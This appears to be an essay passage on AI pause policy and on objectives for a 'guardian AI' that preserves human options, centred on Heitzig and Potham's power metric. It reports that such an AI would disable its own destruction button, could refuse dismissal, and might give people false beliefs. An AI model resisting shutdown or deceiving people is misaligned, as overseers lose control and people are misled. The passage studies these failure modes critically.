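| Amodei's proposed legal wait | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei's block on risky models | When safety has improved enough, at levels still to be set |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | When the regulator is running and has set rules |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Never |

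The pause in the bill has the clearest end condition, but that condition concerns an institution rather than the danger. The pause could end with AI as dangerous as before if the regulator wrote weak rules, or continue for years after the danger had passed if Congress never funded the agency. The ban has no end condition. The Los Angeles Times quotes one of the bill's supporters, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, as saying that a ban would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future". This supports a long ban with regular reviews more than a permanent one.

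Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody knows how to tell when a model is safe, so any condition for lifting restrictions would be unreliable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports this argument from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who think that case-by-case approval could officially certify dangerous models as safe. In the same article, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI calls Amodei's waiting periods "too fast". If they are right, a short pause with a fixed end would be reckless. But better tests could make it possible to tell when a model is safe, and a permanent ban makes no provision for that.

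In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Dario Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. Such a pause could be reasonable as long as people could still end it. Congress, for example, could later repeal even a "permanent" ban on superintelligence. Under a guardian AI, people could end a pause only if the mandate gave them that power.

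## Goals that keep human options open

If a guardian AI's makers guessed wrong about which futures are good, the AI could enforce their guess for ever. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom argues that people who are deeply unsure what to aim for should preserve, and ideally improve, humanity's ability to recognise value and to steer the future accordingly. He appeals to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more about the alternatives.

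A mandate could require the guardian to keep human options open, not just to ensure survival. The guardian would still have to prevent extinction, because extinction would end all options, but it would also have to count a freeze on technology as a loss. To do this, it would need a way to measure how many options people have.

### Counting what people can bring about

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called "empowerment", which is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from an agent's actions to the future states of its world. In a predictable world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about, so an agent with eight possible outcomes has three bits. The agent has fewer bits if chance partly determines what happens.

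Krakovna and colleagues, whose gridworld agent took a human's sushi, doubt that empowerment would have prevented this. An agent that maximised its own empowerment would avoid irreversible damage, but it would also have an incentive to interfere with people's irreversible actions. Penalising only a loss of empowerment would miss some side effects, because the measure ignores which outcomes are available. For example, the agent could save the sushi by putting a vase on the belt in its place. The vase would break, but the agent would have gained one option and lost another, so its empowerment might not change.

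A guardian that maximised people's empowerment rather than its own could still give them the wrong options. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe a person with four possible goals and three moves. One assistant helps her reach whichever goal she has. Another blocks all four goals and gives her seven switches that do nothing useful. She can produce 512 different sequences of events (9 bits) with the switches, but only 13 (about 3.7 bits) with the helpful assistant. An AI that maximised her empowerment, measured this way, would therefore give her the switches. A guardian with the same aim might close every laboratory while offering people endless ways to decorate their homes.

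### Heitzig and Potham's measure

A better measure would count only outcomes that someone might want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed one, and their August 2026 revision, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives most of it from explicit axioms. It works as follows:

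1. A goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want. The AI considers many possible goals and does not try to guess which one she actually has.
2. Her capability, *C*, is the chance that she would attain a given goal if she pursued it, reduced for delay. The AI estimates this from a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes.
3. Her power is *I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ, where the sum covers all her possible goals. If she can choose among *k* goals and be certain of attaining any of them, she has log₂ *k* bits. The parameter ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliable goals over uncertain ones.
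4. The power of the whole population is *P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), where the sum covers all people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure favours the least powerful.
5. The AI combines *P* over all future times and possible outcomes. It gives less weight to later times, and it counts uneven or uncertain power as worse than steady power.
6. It then maximises the result "softly", which means that it chooses better actions more often, but not always.

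In the fourth step, Σ *C*^ζ can be read as a person's effective number of goals. If ξ is 1, each person adds 1 divided by that number to a total, and a lower total is better. Raising someone from one goal to two lowers the total by 0.5, while raising someone from 1,000 goals to a million lowers it by only about 0.001. Heitzig and Potham prove that if several people each have two goals, taking away one person's last choice outweighs any gain to 2^ξ − 1 of the others. If ξ is 33, that would protect each person's last choice against any gain to everyone else now alive.

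Soft maximisation is a precaution against flaws in the measure, which will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. It suits a household robot better than a guardian. If the AI is 1,024 times as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher than the alternative, it will still choose the worse one about once in 1,000 decisions. Repeated mistakes of this kind could do serious harm when a guardian is deciding whether to permit dangerous technologies.

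### How such an AI would behave

Heitzig and Potham work out what an AI with this objective would do in several simple situations, most with only one person. It would offer her a limited menu, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. The best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. With ζ at 2, someone with a β of 3 gets about 19 options, and someone with a β of 1 gets one or two. A guardian that thought poorly of human judgement would therefore offer people very little choice, and would do so to increase their power.

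The AI would also ask for confirmation before carrying out an order it could not undo. If people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and delaying by one step reduces a goal's value by 1 per cent, it asks once and then obeys. It would commit to predictable behaviour where it could, since people plan better when they know what it will do.

More worryingly, in most of the cases Heitzig and Potham examined, the AI would disable a button that destroyed it, though it would let a person pause it unless it expected her to do so too often. Destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help, which the measure counts as a loss of power. A guardian could refuse to be dismissed for the same reason. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may break down or turn against people at any time, which would give it a reason not to let them become dependent on it.

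They hypothesize, without a formal analysis, that the AI would protect people from harm too. It would give someone the means to hurt herself only if it thought she very probably wouldn't use them, and would be even less willing to give her the means to hurt others. They admit that it might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them less able to achieve their goals.

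The evidence so far consists of proofs and small calculations. Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper and call for independent attempts to find failures in the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used simulations to compare measures, but did not test how an AI that maximised one would behave. Across 1,000 random environments, the average rank correlation between empowerment and a quantity that rises with human power was 0.58, where 1 would mean they always ranked situations in the same order.

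### The price of reliability

The preference for reliable goals could bring back overprotection. Suppose a guardian must choose between two lives for a person: a narrow one in which she is certain to attain any of three goals, and a broad one in which she has a 50 per cent chance of attaining any of ten.

| | Narrow life | Broad life | Guardian's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 2 | 3 × 1² = 3 | 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 | Narrow |
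| ζ = 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | Broad |

The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1, so the second row is just outside the permitted range. But the guardian switches from the broad life to the narrow one when ζ rises above about 1.74, which is well within that range. Suppose the narrow life's three goals are among the broad life's ten, and she is equally likely to want any of the ten. She then gets what she wants 30 per cent of the time in the narrow life and 50 per cent of the time in the broad one. At a ζ of 2, the guardian would still choose the narrow life for her.

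Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2 partly for reasons of symmetry. At that value, a person who has no influence over which of *k* equally likely outcomes occurs has −log₂ *k* bits, as far below zero as someone with full control is above it. This symmetry doesn't establish how much security people would want in exchange for lost possibilities. In their 2025 paper, they defend the preference for reliability by arguing that someone choosing between two certain outcomes seems more powerful than someone choosing between two coin tosses. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the preference should be.

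The same parameter gives unlikely goals very little weight. At a ζ of 2, 10,000 goals with a 1 per cent chance of success count as much as one certain goal. Delay has a similar effect. If each year reduces a goal's value by 1 per cent, a goal certain to succeed in 500 years has a *C* of about 0.007 and adds only 0.00004 to the sum. Much of science and nearly all of interstellar travel would therefore add almost nothing.

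The guardian could instead raise the chance of attaining each of the ten goals in the broad life. If it raised that chance from 50 to 55 per cent, the broad life would score slightly more than 3, which is higher than the narrow life's score. The narrow life is therefore a danger mainly where the guardian can't make success more likely, as may be true of untried technology.

Extinction risk creates a separate problem. Suppose that everyone has *X* effective goals, and a new technology would raise this to *X*′ but has a probability *r* of killing everyone. Set ξ and the parameters for uneven and uncertain power to 1, and let the guardian count the dead as having zero bits for ever. It should then allow the technology only if

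*r* + (1 − *r*)/*X*′ < 1/*X*

If the technology would double everyone's goals from 1,000 to 2,000, the guardian could accept a risk of up to about one in 2,000. Even an unlimited number of new goals would justify a risk of no more than one in 1,000. The earlier expected-value formula would allow a risk of up to 50 per cent for a future twice as good. The limit also becomes stricter as people gain options. If everyone already had a million goals, the guardian could accept at most a one-in-a-million risk to add more. A limit this strict could effectively freeze technological development.

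### Which options, and whose

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others. If a list had 999 holiday destinations and a single entry for science, and people could be certain of attaining all of them, banning science would lower each person's score by about 0.0014 bits. One alternative is to treat every possible course of events as a goal, but the result would then depend on how finely the AI's model divides up the world. A model with more detail about holidays than about science would again give science too little weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI pursuing a measure of this kind could game the choice of its own goals. They do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

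Future people are even harder to include. In the formula for *P*, each person adds a positive amount to a total that should be as low as possible, so another birth always makes the result worse, however free the child would be. If the guardian removed the dead from the calculation, killing people would improve the result. Counting the dead at zero bits solves that problem but doesn't settle how to count people who are never born. Each further year of history also adds to the total. If the designers ended the calculation at extinction, a patient guardian might prefer early extinction to a long future. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, when an AI applies the measure at very large scale.

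Some options endanger other people. A microbiologist who can make vaccines may also be able to make a weapon, and both abilities count towards her power. The danger to everyone else would normally outweigh her loss of the ability to make a weapon, but the guardian might have to stop her from making vaccines too. Its decision would depend heavily on how likely it thought she was to misuse her knowledge. Heitzig and Potham have not yet studied people's ability to affect one another's power.

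Some choices remove options. Once people launch probes that nobody can recall, for example, they can no longer choose whether to launch them. The confirmation example is somewhat reassuring because the AI eventually obeys. Even if delaying by one step reduced a goal's value by only a millionth, the AI would ask for confirmation just five times. But that result assumes an AI that cares only about people's power at the present moment. A patient guardian would have another reason to delay, since people keep the choice only until they use it. And if a generation voted for limits that its descendants could never lift, the guardian would have to choose between that generation's options and everyone else's.

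### Combining options with a risk cap

A measure of options could be just one part of the guardian's goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could pursue another task as long as it kept expected long-term human power at least as high as it would be if today's level continued for ever. A guardian's mandate could combine a rule about options with a cap on extinction risk. The guardian would then measure options only in futures where people survive, because the cap would cover the risk of extinction.

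The earlier three-policy example shows the difference this makes. Suppose that the policies would eventually give each survivor the following effective numbers of goals (the numbers are invented). The score is the left-hand side of the inequality above, so lower is better:

| Policy | Total extinction risk | Goals per survivor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open development | 9.6% | 6,000 | 0.096 |
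| Licensed development | 2.0% | 5,000 | 0.020 |
| Freeze | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.002 |

A guardian that pursued only human power would choose the freeze, even though it leaves survivors with far fewer goals they can achieve, because extinction risk affects the score most. If extinction risk were capped at 5 per cent and the guardian had to choose the permitted policy that left the most options, it would choose licensing.

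The cap does not help much if the second duty is only to keep people from losing options. If each person has 1,000 goals open to them today, the freeze satisfies that duty by keeping those goals open. The guardian's second duty must therefore be to increase people's options wherever the cap allows. This duty resembles the least-restrictive rule, with restriction measured by lost options, but it also covers opportunities people have never had.

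Outsiders would need a way to check that the guardian was fulfilling this duty. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring how often people achieve the goals they pursue, compared with how often they would succeed by chance. This could reveal a guardian that obstructed people's projects, but not one whose restrictions had lasted so long that people no longer attempted what it prohibited. After a few generations of a ban on space travel, nobody might be trying to build a starship, and the measured success rate could still be high. Outsiders would also have to test whether people could do things that nobody was currently attempting.
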